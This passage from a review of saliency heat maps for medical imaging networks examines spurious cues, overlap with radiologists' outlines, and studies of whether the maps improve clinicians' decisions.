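| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

An increase of 13.85 is enough to raise a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Few of the random edits, which used patches of the same size, had a larger effect, so it is unlikely that just any edit of that size would have done the same. Exchanging the letters also moved the two scores in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted. These results show that the letters can decide an answer, but they come from single films and so don't measure how often this happens.

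A good result at another hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is linked with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network can use it and still do well on the external test.

### Patterns in DNA

Biologists use the same approach to look for real patterns rather than spurious ones. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to DNA, often at short recurring sequences called motifs. The network BPNet predicts from a DNA sequence where and how strongly such a protein binds. DeepLIFT then gives each letter of the sequence an attribution, and the program TF-MoDISco clusters the stretches with high attributions into motifs, much as spectral relevance analysis clusters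 heat maps.

*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* used this procedure for five proteins and located the resulting motifs in the genome, to select stretches of DNA whose effect on gene activity could then be measured. The researchers chose the motifs partly for their similarity to known ones, which makes each motif more credible but makes the procedure less likely to find something unexpected.

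The most extensive use comes from a public database of binding patterns. *JASPAR 2026* trained a separate BPNet model on each of many human binding datasets and obtained motifs for 240 transcription factors. It then checked the motifs against laboratory evidence from outside living cells, which had not been used to train the networks. This is stronger support than agreement between two analyses of the same data. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* made that weaker kind of comparison, scoring about 328,000 possible binding sites from the same experiment with DeepLIFT and an existing statistical method. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43. Of the 51,730 sites that were significant by at least one method, only 20.4% were significant by both, though this was four times as many as expected by chance.

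Attribution methods are well suited to genomics. A motif is a short run of DNA letters, so it has a definite position in the sequence. It occurs at thousands of sites, which makes recurring patterns easy to find. Laboratories can also change single letters and measure the result.

### When nobody suspects the cue

Finding such a cue is harder for a developer who receives a finished network and does not know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and trained networks on the altered images. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. More than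 85% of these images switched to the cue's class in a "spurious" network, compared with fewer than 10% in a "normal" network, whichever cue was added.

They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that scores two random images close to 0. The table shows how closely maps of images with the tag resembled a map marking only the tag, which would be the correct map for a spurious network.

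| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when it is present, but they also seem to highlight it for networks that do not rely on it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the tag better than those of the spurious one. The measure may exaggerate these false alarms, because the correct map is blank outside the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it. Even so, adding the tag to an image and checking how the network's output changes distinguishes the networks far more clearly than the maps do. A developer can check a false alarm with a few extra runs, but a radiologist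 who cannot edit the film could reject a sound network because of one.

If the user has only images without the tag, the map cannot mark it. She would have to notice something odd in the rest of the map, and she would hardly know what to look for without a normal network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may nevertheless reveal unknown cues. However, a measurable difference between two networks' maps does not show that a user with only one network would notice a problem.

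Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who saw only the predictions of a spurious network gave it a median rating of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3. Warning people about possible spurious cues changed neither rating. A normal network with SmoothGrad maps got 4, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt about the spurious network, but not enough for people to reject it. The only median below 3 came from people who had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag itself, instead of a heat map.

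In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. One trigger was a small patch showing a strawberry, which made the network label a red wolf as a goose. They ran 16 attribution methods on images containing such a patch, which covered about 8% of the image, and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's outline. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, although the patches changed the network's answer more than 90% of the time.

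These methods also had the advantage of being given images that already contained the trigger, which a developer may not have. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with such images could simply study how the network handles them. They had more success, though still limited, with tools that need no examples of the trigger because they construct new images to make the network give a particular answer.

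Another approach, described by Bacha and George (2025) in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, measures how strongly each training image influenced a prediction and then computes which of its pixels account for that influence. If a network learned to expect a patch on every cow, it may misclassify a cow without one. A map of the influential training images can show the patch, but a map of the misclassified photograph can't, because the patch isn't in it. The user needs access to the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished system rarely has.

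### Cues that are not places

A heat map can only mark places. Suppose a hospital with many pneumonia patients has a scanner that produces brighter films, and a network has learned to use the average brightness of the N pixels as its score:

S = (x1 + x2 + ... + xN) / N

If a network's score is the mean brightness of a chest X-ray's N pixels, the gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so the gradient map is one even colour. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives pixel i an attribution of xi/N, where xi is its brightness, so the map is a copy of the film, strongest over the bones, the heart and any cloudy patch in the lungs. These attributions are correct and satisfy completeness, yet a radiologist would probably conclude that the network was examining the anatomy. Darkening the whole film by 10% would lower the score by 10%, which would show a developer that the score depends on brightness.

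Contrast and blur cause similar trouble because they are relations between pixels. In Adebayo and colleagues' blur experiment on hands, the maps of spurious networks scored only 0.13 to 0.21 for similarity to the correct map, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 when the cue was the tag.

One can test the data for such cues before explaining any network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains classifiers that respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can tell COVID-19 films from the others better than chance, the property is available as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Altering the sharpness or contrast of films would show whether a network actually uses an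 available shortcut.

A cue can also overlap the real finding. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, which appears on the X-ray in the same part of the chest. A map that highlights this area can't show whether the network detects the collapse or the drain. The developer can find out by editing the drain out of the image and leaving the lung unchanged.

### What separates the successes from the failures

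The successful and unsuccessful searches differed more in their circumstances than in their methods. DeGrave and colleagues succeeded with a variant of integrated gradients, while plain integrated gradients was among the methods that gave false alarms about the hospital tag. In the successful searches, the cue occupied its own area of the image, appeared in many of the images studied, and was something a person would recognise as irrelevant once she saw it. The researchers could also edit the cue, so a misleading map would have done little harm. The published successes probably also make the methods look more reliable than they are, because cues that nobody finds go unreported.

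Recent search methods are meant to rely less on someone noticing a pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares different models' rankings across a whole dataset. A statistical test estimates how often chance would produce the same agreement. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to find recurring cues, then masks the marked regions to see whether performance changes. It includes both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

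*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests partial reliance by adding a coloured block to a growing share of the training images and training a new classifier at each level. As a classifier relies more on the block, its attributions to real features, such as parts of a face, should shrink. This design is closer to practice than an all-or-nothing cue, but the paper calculates its correlations from only four levels, too few to rank methods with confidence. For chest X-rays, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches a transformer for the components that carry a shortcut based on annotations. It notes that earlier research had established such shortcuts from behaviour without identifying their mechanism.

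A model that takes both pictures and text may rely on cues outside the picture. *PragMatch* (2026) recommends removing or altering each kind of input in turn, and cites an experiment in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance after the diagrams were removed. A heat map over the diagram could not have shown what those answers were based on.

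## Comparing heat maps with what experts mark

Another check is to lay the heat map over a radiologist's outline of the disease and measure how well the two match. This takes much less work than editing films and gives a single number that a hospital can compare between products, but the number measures the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

### Overlap and hits

Researchers mostly use two measures. To compute intersection over union (IoU), they keep only the map's cells above a threshold, then divide the area that the remaining region shares with the outline by the total area the two cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. The hit rate is the share of maps that score a hit in the pointing game, with the outline as the target.

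Suppose a film has 16 cells and the radiologist outlines four of them. One map is broad and the other has a sharp peak.

| Map | Values in the four outlined cells | Values outside the outline | IoU at threshold 0.3 | IoU at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.4 in four cells, 0 in eight | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Peaked | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 in one cell, 0 in eleven | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

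The peaked map scores higher at 0.3 and the broad map scores higher at 0.7. Both count as hits because their highest values lie inside the outline. The outline covers a quarter of the film, so a quarter of randomly chosen points would also be hits. A hit rate therefore means little without knowing how large the outlines are.

Aksoy found such reversals on the 500 photographs of skin lesions. The table gives the average IoU for five of the seven methods compared. XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

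| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first, although its score never changes. Its maps probably had only two values, 1 in the superpixels it selected and 0 elsewhere, so every threshold kept the same region. Aksoy recommends combining the results from 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95. This stops a researcher from picking the threshold that suits a favourite method, but it gives every threshold the same weight, while a radiologist whose software shows only the hottest colours sees something closer to the last column.

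The hit rate needs no threshold. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, calls overlap the wrong measure for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing a lesion's exact edge. The argument is reasonable, but the hit rate depends on a single pixel. A map that assigns 1 to a nodule and 0.99 to the hospital's marker scores a hit, as does a map that highlights only the nodule.

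### Ten findings on chest X-rays

The fullest comparison for chest X-rays, published in 2022, produced CheXlocalize, a public set of radiologists' outlines that later studies have reused. The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four on DenseNet-121 only.

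The test set had 668 films from 500 patients and covered ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), oedema, a widened central chest, lung lesions, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how well one expert matches another. These three knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

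Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the researchers compared that combination with the radiologists.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's average gap from the radiologists | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gap for lung lesions, the largest of the ten | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
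| Grad-CAM's score for support devices | 0.163 | 0.355 |

A network can classify a finding well even when its heat maps locate it badly, as happened with support devices. The network scored 0.969 for them, one of its best results, on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the map's highest point fell on a device in only about a third of cases, while the radiologists hit one in more than 90%.

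Grad-CAM had a higher overlap score (IoU) than the radiologists for atelectasis and consolidation, by 128.1% for consolidation. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' score for consolidation must have been below about 0.44, so the two groups of radiologists outlined the same finding quite differently. Their outlines matched best for the enlarged heart, but the average IoU was still only 0.720. A vendor's IoU of 0.5 could therefore be poor for one finding and better than a second radiologist's for another.

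The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape, and they tended to merge separate patches of disease into one large blotch. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the cause. Overlap with the experts' marks was greater when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation across all ten findings was only 0.285, so a radiologist can't rely on high confidence to mean that the map is in the right place.

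The gap remains with more recent networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the same collection. The hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. The transformer's lower figure may be partly due to Grad-CAM, which suits transformers less well.

In the same study, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.487 on films from the American hospital used as the internal test, 0.541 on films from a second American hospital and 0.327 on films from two hospitals in Vietnam. The change of hospital may not explain all of the drop in Vietnam, because the reference marks were boxes in the first and third sets but outlines in the second, and hit rates also depended strongly on the finding. For an enlarged heart, the rate at the first hospital was 0.964, but a heart is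 large and always in roughly the same place, so a map could hit it without responding to anything unusual about the film.

### Matching the usual place

Suppose 80% of the cases of some disease are in the lower right lung. A program that colours that area on every film, without processing the film, gets a hit rate of about 80%. To show that a heat map depends on the individual film, researchers have to beat that hit rate or test the map on the other 20% of cases.

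In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in words: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. According to a Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, the team compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' marks in three public collections and in an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 matched the marks best, followed by MedGemma. But on typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than simple templates made from average anatomical data. The locations MAIRA-2 and MedGemma highlighted depended on the image only when the finding differed clearly from the average.

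The New Indian Express reports that the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging has accepted the work, and gives a possible explanation from the principal investigator, Syed Faizan. The models located disease less well when the team removed the diagnostic information, so they may reach a diagnosis first and then use it to place the map. Such a map would usually fall in a sensible place but would not show what led to the diagnosis.

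The audit also included a 124-case study in which two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, even though MAIRA-2's had greater overlap. The researchers suggest that radiologists may prefer a broader map because they want to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. With only two radiologists, the preference could also reflect personal taste. Neither the ratings nor the overlap shows which model's maps are more faithful.

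Other tests of vision-language models give similar reasons for caution. In *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 was good at locating findings that always occur in the same part of the chest but had trouble with those that can occur anywhere. Knowledge of anatomy alone could produce that pattern, though findings that can occur anywhere may simply be harder to see.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) used a different control, moving the radiologists' boxes. On 637 cases, 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the true boxes, 4.2% inside boxes shifted to one side and about 5% inside boxes placed at random. The comparison shows that the attention did not favour the disease, which the first figure alone could not have shown because small boxes could also explain a low share. The finding seems to conflict with the Hyderabad audit's better result for MedGemma on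 atypical cases, but the two used different images and may have extracted the maps differently. The extraction method can greatly affect the result. On the CheXlocalize outlines, maps that multiplied attention by its gradient had hit rates of 44% to 51%, while raw attention had 7.2% before extra training and 42.9% after it.

These results concern attention maps from vision-language models and do not apply to those from ordinary X-ray classifiers. *Attention Without Grounding* ran the same test on two such classifiers, and both clearly beat a shuffled comparison on every measure. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that medical vision-language models' attention matched experts' marks poorly on medical images, although the models could locate things well in everyday photographs.

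### Thirty-six radiologists and the same highlighted areas

Overlap measures treat the expert's outline as correct, but experts can disagree even about what a highlighted area contains. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung CT scans. A network had classified the scans as benign or malignant, getting five wrong. The radiologists, who had an average of 11.5 years of experience, described the highlighted regions in the words they would use in a report. They made 1,009 annotations covering 41 areas. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five of these areas (12%).

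The average rate of agreement was much higher than 12%, ranging from 50% to 72% depending on whether the scan was benign or malignant and whether the network had classified it correctly. The 12% therefore seems to count only areas where the radiologists were almost unanimous. However, the areas that Gandomkar and colleagues single out for near-perfect agreement were vessels and an area at the diaphragm or ribs, not nodules, which matter most in screening for lung cancer.

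On the three benign scans that the network had called malignant, most radiologists also labelled the area a nodule. They used some words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than on benign scans that the network had classified correctly. The map had directed them to a suspicious area, and nothing there gave them a reason to reject the network's answer. The pointing game would count a radiologist's mark on the same spot as a hit whether the network was right or wrong.

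### When the map and the outline differ

A faithful map can get the lowest possible IoU. For the pneumonia network that relies only on the hospital's marker, a faithful map would highlight the marker and have an IoU of 0 with the cloudy patch that experts mark, while an unfaithful map of the patch could score 1.

The CheXlocalize researchers recognise that a poor match can come from a network that relies on the wrong evidence, a method that misrepresents a sound network, or both, and that their data cannot separate these causes. They conclude that nobody should use heat maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of the image. A poor match can also occur when neither the network nor the map is at fault. For example, a network might compare the two lungs, and a faithful map would then also mark the healthy one, which a radiologist would leave outside the outline.

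In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heat maps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and accepted 54.3% of them. Another 26.7% were completely off target, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices. The attention may have followed the sharp contrast of the metal without affecting the result, the model may have learned a spurious cue, or the devices may be weak but genuine evidence of urgency, since patients who have them are often seriously ill. There is reason to suspect the model itself, because its agreement with a radiologist on urgency was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

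When a heat map differs from a radiologist's outline, someone who can rerun the network can narrow down the reason by covering each area in turn. They can then compare both results with the effect of covering patches of the same size elsewhere in the image.

| Covering the marked area lowers the score | Covering the outlined area lowers the score | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The map is right about the network, which uses evidence outside the outline |
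| No | Yes | The map is wrong about the network, which uses the evidence the radiologist outlined |
| Yes | Yes | The network uses both areas, and the map is incomplete |
| No | No | Either area may be enough without the other, or the evidence is elsewhere; cover both at once |

The first row still does not show whether the evidence outside the outline is spurious. Once a radiologist knows which part of the film the score depends on, she can answer that medical question better than a developer can.

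### When they match

When a heat map matches an expert's outline, covering the matched area shows whether the network's score depends on it. Without this test, a match supports only a claim about location, and only if the map also beats a template and does well on atypical cases. A map can mark the right place for a class that the network has practically ruled out. Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" did so when the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

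Some users may only need to know where a finding is. A radiologist looking for nodules she might have missed can use a map that reliably falls on nodules, whether or not it explains the model's score. The right evidence for this use is the hit rate on small and unusually placed nodules, and Grad-CAM fell further behind the radiologists on lung lesions than on any other finding. A high hit rate is little help, however, in deciding whether to believe a score of 0.9.

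## Whether heat maps improve experts' decisions

A radiologist who has read a chest X-ray and then sees a network's pneumonia score of 0.9 must decide whether to change her mind. A helpful heat map will make her follow the score more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving experts cases with known answers and counting their mistakes with and without the map.

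### The comparison that isolates the map

A fair test has three conditions: the expert alone, the expert with the prediction, and the expert with both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation's effect is only the difference between the second and third conditions, because the difference between the first two is due to the prediction.

Some of the predictions have to be wrong, and the researchers have to report those cases separately. Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers and is right on a share p of the films, and a map makes the radiologist agree with it d percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy changes by

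p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d

With p = 0.9 and d = 5, she gains 4 points. But the map hasn't helped her tell good predictions from bad ones, and she makes more mistakes on the films that the network gets wrong. A map that only makes experts more likely to accept the network's predictions will raise their accuracy whenever the network is right more than half the time. Researchers could cancel this effect by choosing cases so that half the predictions are wrong, but experts who see a network fail that often may start ignoring its predictions.

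Before-and-after studies leave out the second condition. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 lung CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which cut mistakes from about 30 to about one per 912 images, and reading time fell by about 25%.

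At least three things had changed by the second reading. The radiologists had seen the images before, they had a map, and the map probably revealed the network's answer, because a bright spot on a nodule amounts to a diagnosis. The network was right on 905 of 912 test images, apparently the same ones the radiologists read, so a radiologist who copied its answers would have scored 99.2%. Copying could explain 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained. The test images also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 912 separate cases. Nady and colleagues credit Grad-CAM with the improvement, but their design can't show how much of it, if any, the maps caused.

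### Good ratings and small studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. The studies came from a search of five databases up to November 2025. Attribution methods appear in 37 of them, including 20 with Grad-CAM. The table shows how many studies directly measured each outcome, with all forms of explanation combined.

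| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the system is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 51 studies had 861 participants, including 118 non-experts from a single study. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer participants. The reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, including the one with non-experts.

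Most of the results on understanding and trust come from clinicians' ratings of their own experience, and these ratings can be wrong. In one of the eight better studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that experts trusted the network more after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of evaluations. Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because it may rise equally for right and wrong predictions. In that case, the maps only make experts more likely to accept whatever the network predicts, as in the calculation above.

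A study can count as positive in the accuracy row even if all the improvement came from the system's prediction and none from the explanation. One of the 23 positive studies is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024). Ud Din and colleagues list it as an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% with a system that included explanations, but almost all of that improvement came before the participants saw any explanation.

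### What the map adds to the prediction

Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to grade brain tumours called gliomas on up to 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons chose between glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, and a lower grade. For each scan, they answered first on their own, again after seeing the network's answer, and a third time after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness to this network.

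The surgeons averaged 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the map was not. The network alone scored 88.0%, about the same as the surgeons with both aids.

The paper also reports how often the surgeon and the network were both right about the same scan, so readers can separate good predictions from bad ones.

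| Network's answer | Decisions | Surgeon right alone | Right after the prediction | Right after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 670 | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Wrong | 89 | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

Even without a heat map, the surgeons were selective about following the network. When its prediction differed from their answer, they switched to it in 38% of cases if it was right and in 16% if it was wrong. Seeing the map then led them to change 13 of the 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. On the scans that the network got wrong, the surgeons had lost eight correct answers after seeing its prediction, and the map led to a net gain of one.

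The bottom row is based on only three scans, each read by about 30 surgeons, and Jin and colleagues question the recorded grade of one of them. The fixed order is also a weakness, because the surgeons had already given two answers before they saw the map and may have been reluctant to change their answer.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided the second problem by using separate groups. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes in photographs of children's faces. For each syndrome, they included two photographs that the network had classified correctly and one that it had misclassified. The geneticists first diagnosed each of 18 photographs unaided. Then one randomly chosen group saw only the network's probabilities, and the other also saw a DeepLIFT map and a chart of how much the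 eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the network's output. Confidence in the table is on a five-point scale.

| Change from the unaided answer | Prediction only (18 people) | Prediction and map (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the network was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the network was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Accuracy over all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
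| Confidence when the network was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the network was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The group that saw maps gained slightly less accuracy, but the groups were small. Given the reported spread of results, the maps' true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 points worse to 7 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The confidence results suggest some benefit, since the geneticists who saw maps became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Sümer and colleagues caution that a larger study would have to confirm this.

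The geneticists did not find the maps useful, rating them −0.44 on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated the charts −0.55 and the bare probabilities +0.54. The review by Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless lists this study among those with favourable perceptions of saliency maps. The reviewers used a language model to help extract the data, and although they checked the results by hand, other entries in their tallies may also need checking against the original papers.

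Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the map before the network's diagnosis, reversing the usual order. Their 94 participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Average accuracy was 52.2% unaided, 52.8% after a Grad-CAM map and clearly higher, at 60.6%, after the diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The paper's raw counts give 52.7% unaided and 51.6% after the map, so it is uncertain whether the map raised or lowered accuracy.

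The map made participants significantly less accurate on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Their accuracy fell by about 4 points according to the paper's table and about 8 according to its text. This was a hard test for any explanation, because the network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, which they would not do in a clinic.

The review describes several more studies that compared explanations with the prediction alone. Natali and colleagues (2023) found that adding coloured saliency maps to predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians predictions to help them diagnose breast cancer, then added confidence scores, and then maps of the tumour's location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy fell as the detail increased, the clinicians found the system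 harder to understand, and their trust did not change.

Some of these failures may be due to poor maps. Ten radiologists surveyed by Gulum and colleagues (2024) gave low ratings to all of the attribution methods they were shown for lesions on prostate MRI, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. An earlier study by the same group, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting the lesions. But poor maps cannot be the whole explanation, since Jin and colleagues chose theirs with some care and also saw no effect.

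### When the prediction is wrong

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The studies above are strong evidence that it happens. Wrong predictions lowered the neurosurgeons' accuracy by about 9 points and the geneticists' by about 21. In the X-ray study by Rainey and colleagues, all the feedback combined lowered accuracy on the cases the network got wrong by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 points for qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the map had changed their minds (23.5% against 14.3%), so experience seems to offer some protection.

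In the largest experiment on whether explanations help experts recognise wrong predictions, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. This result does not support the common proposal that experts who see the reasons for a wrong prediction will recognise them as bad. Rezazade Mehrizi's team drew up the explanations by hand, without Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so the result is evidence against the format rather than any particular attribution method.

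One reason may be that wrong predictions often come with plausible maps. Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely each map matched their own judgement, and published four examples.

| Tumour | Network's answer | Average rating of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | Right | 7.27 |
| Lower grade | Right | 3.13 |
| Glioblastoma | Wrong | 4.13 |
| Lower grade | Wrong | 6.65 |

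A surgeon who trusted the network only when its map looked good would have been right about the two glioblastomas and wrong about the two lower-grade tumours. Jin and colleagues chose these four cases to illustrate every combination, so the table shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. They also question the recorded grade of the last scan. Surgeons disagreed widely about the same map, with standard deviations between 2.4 and 3.0 points, which makes a map's appearance an even poorer warning signal.

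A photograph in the genetics study shows how a map can raise doubt without leading to the right answer. The child had Kabuki syndrome, but the network diagnosed 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team thought the highlight might have distracted the geneticists or made them doubt Kabuki syndrome, since few clinicians know about this sign. The geneticists who saw the map were less confident in their answers, but their accuracy fell further than that of the group without it.

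Experts may also fail to examine explanations more closely when they need to. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes while an AI system gave them safe and unsafe recommendations. According to the review, the physicians paid no more attention to the saliency explanations when the advice was unsafe. In the glioma study, 23 of the 35 surgeons asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of the scans. They asked more often when the network disagreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that the surgeon and the network share, which occurred in 39 of the 89 decisions on scans that the network got wrong.

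High agreement with a system does not by itself prove over-reliance. Bergomi and colleagues (2025) tested several explanation formats, including SHAP, with ten clinicians, who complied with 86% of the predictions. The review describes this in one place as the rate for cases the system had deliberately misclassified, and in another as the rate for predictions in general. An 86% rate would be alarming for the misclassified cases, but it could be quite reasonable for predictions in general if about 86% of them were correct. Either way, showing that the explanations caused the compliance would require a comparison with clinicians who saw only the predictions.

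### Where maps seem to help

Jungmann and colleagues (2023), however, reported that measures to make an algorithm more transparent improved radiologists' classification of suspicious breast findings, and another study found that nine readers were more accurate with attribution maps. The review rates both studies at high risk of bias, as it does every study with fewer than ten clinicians, and Jungmann and colleagues had only four. Both also compared performance before and after, so, like the lung CT study, they cannot show whether the maps helped.

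A heat map's design can affect experts' accuracy. In an experiment by Famiglini and colleagues (2024) with 16 clinicians, activation maps taken from lower-level features and drawn in traditional colours led to higher accuracy than maps from higher-level features. The usual practice, however, is to take Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer. This result does not show that the maps are better than no map, but it suggests that some of the disappointing trials used poorly designed maps.

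Evidence from real clinical work is scarce. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues count four studies with real or near-real patient encounters. In one, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with a system that gave real-time explanations. In another, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave emergency physicians a network's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia with a heat map. According to the review, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review reports no comparison with the prediction alone for either study, so the maps' contribution is unclear even if both results are accurate.

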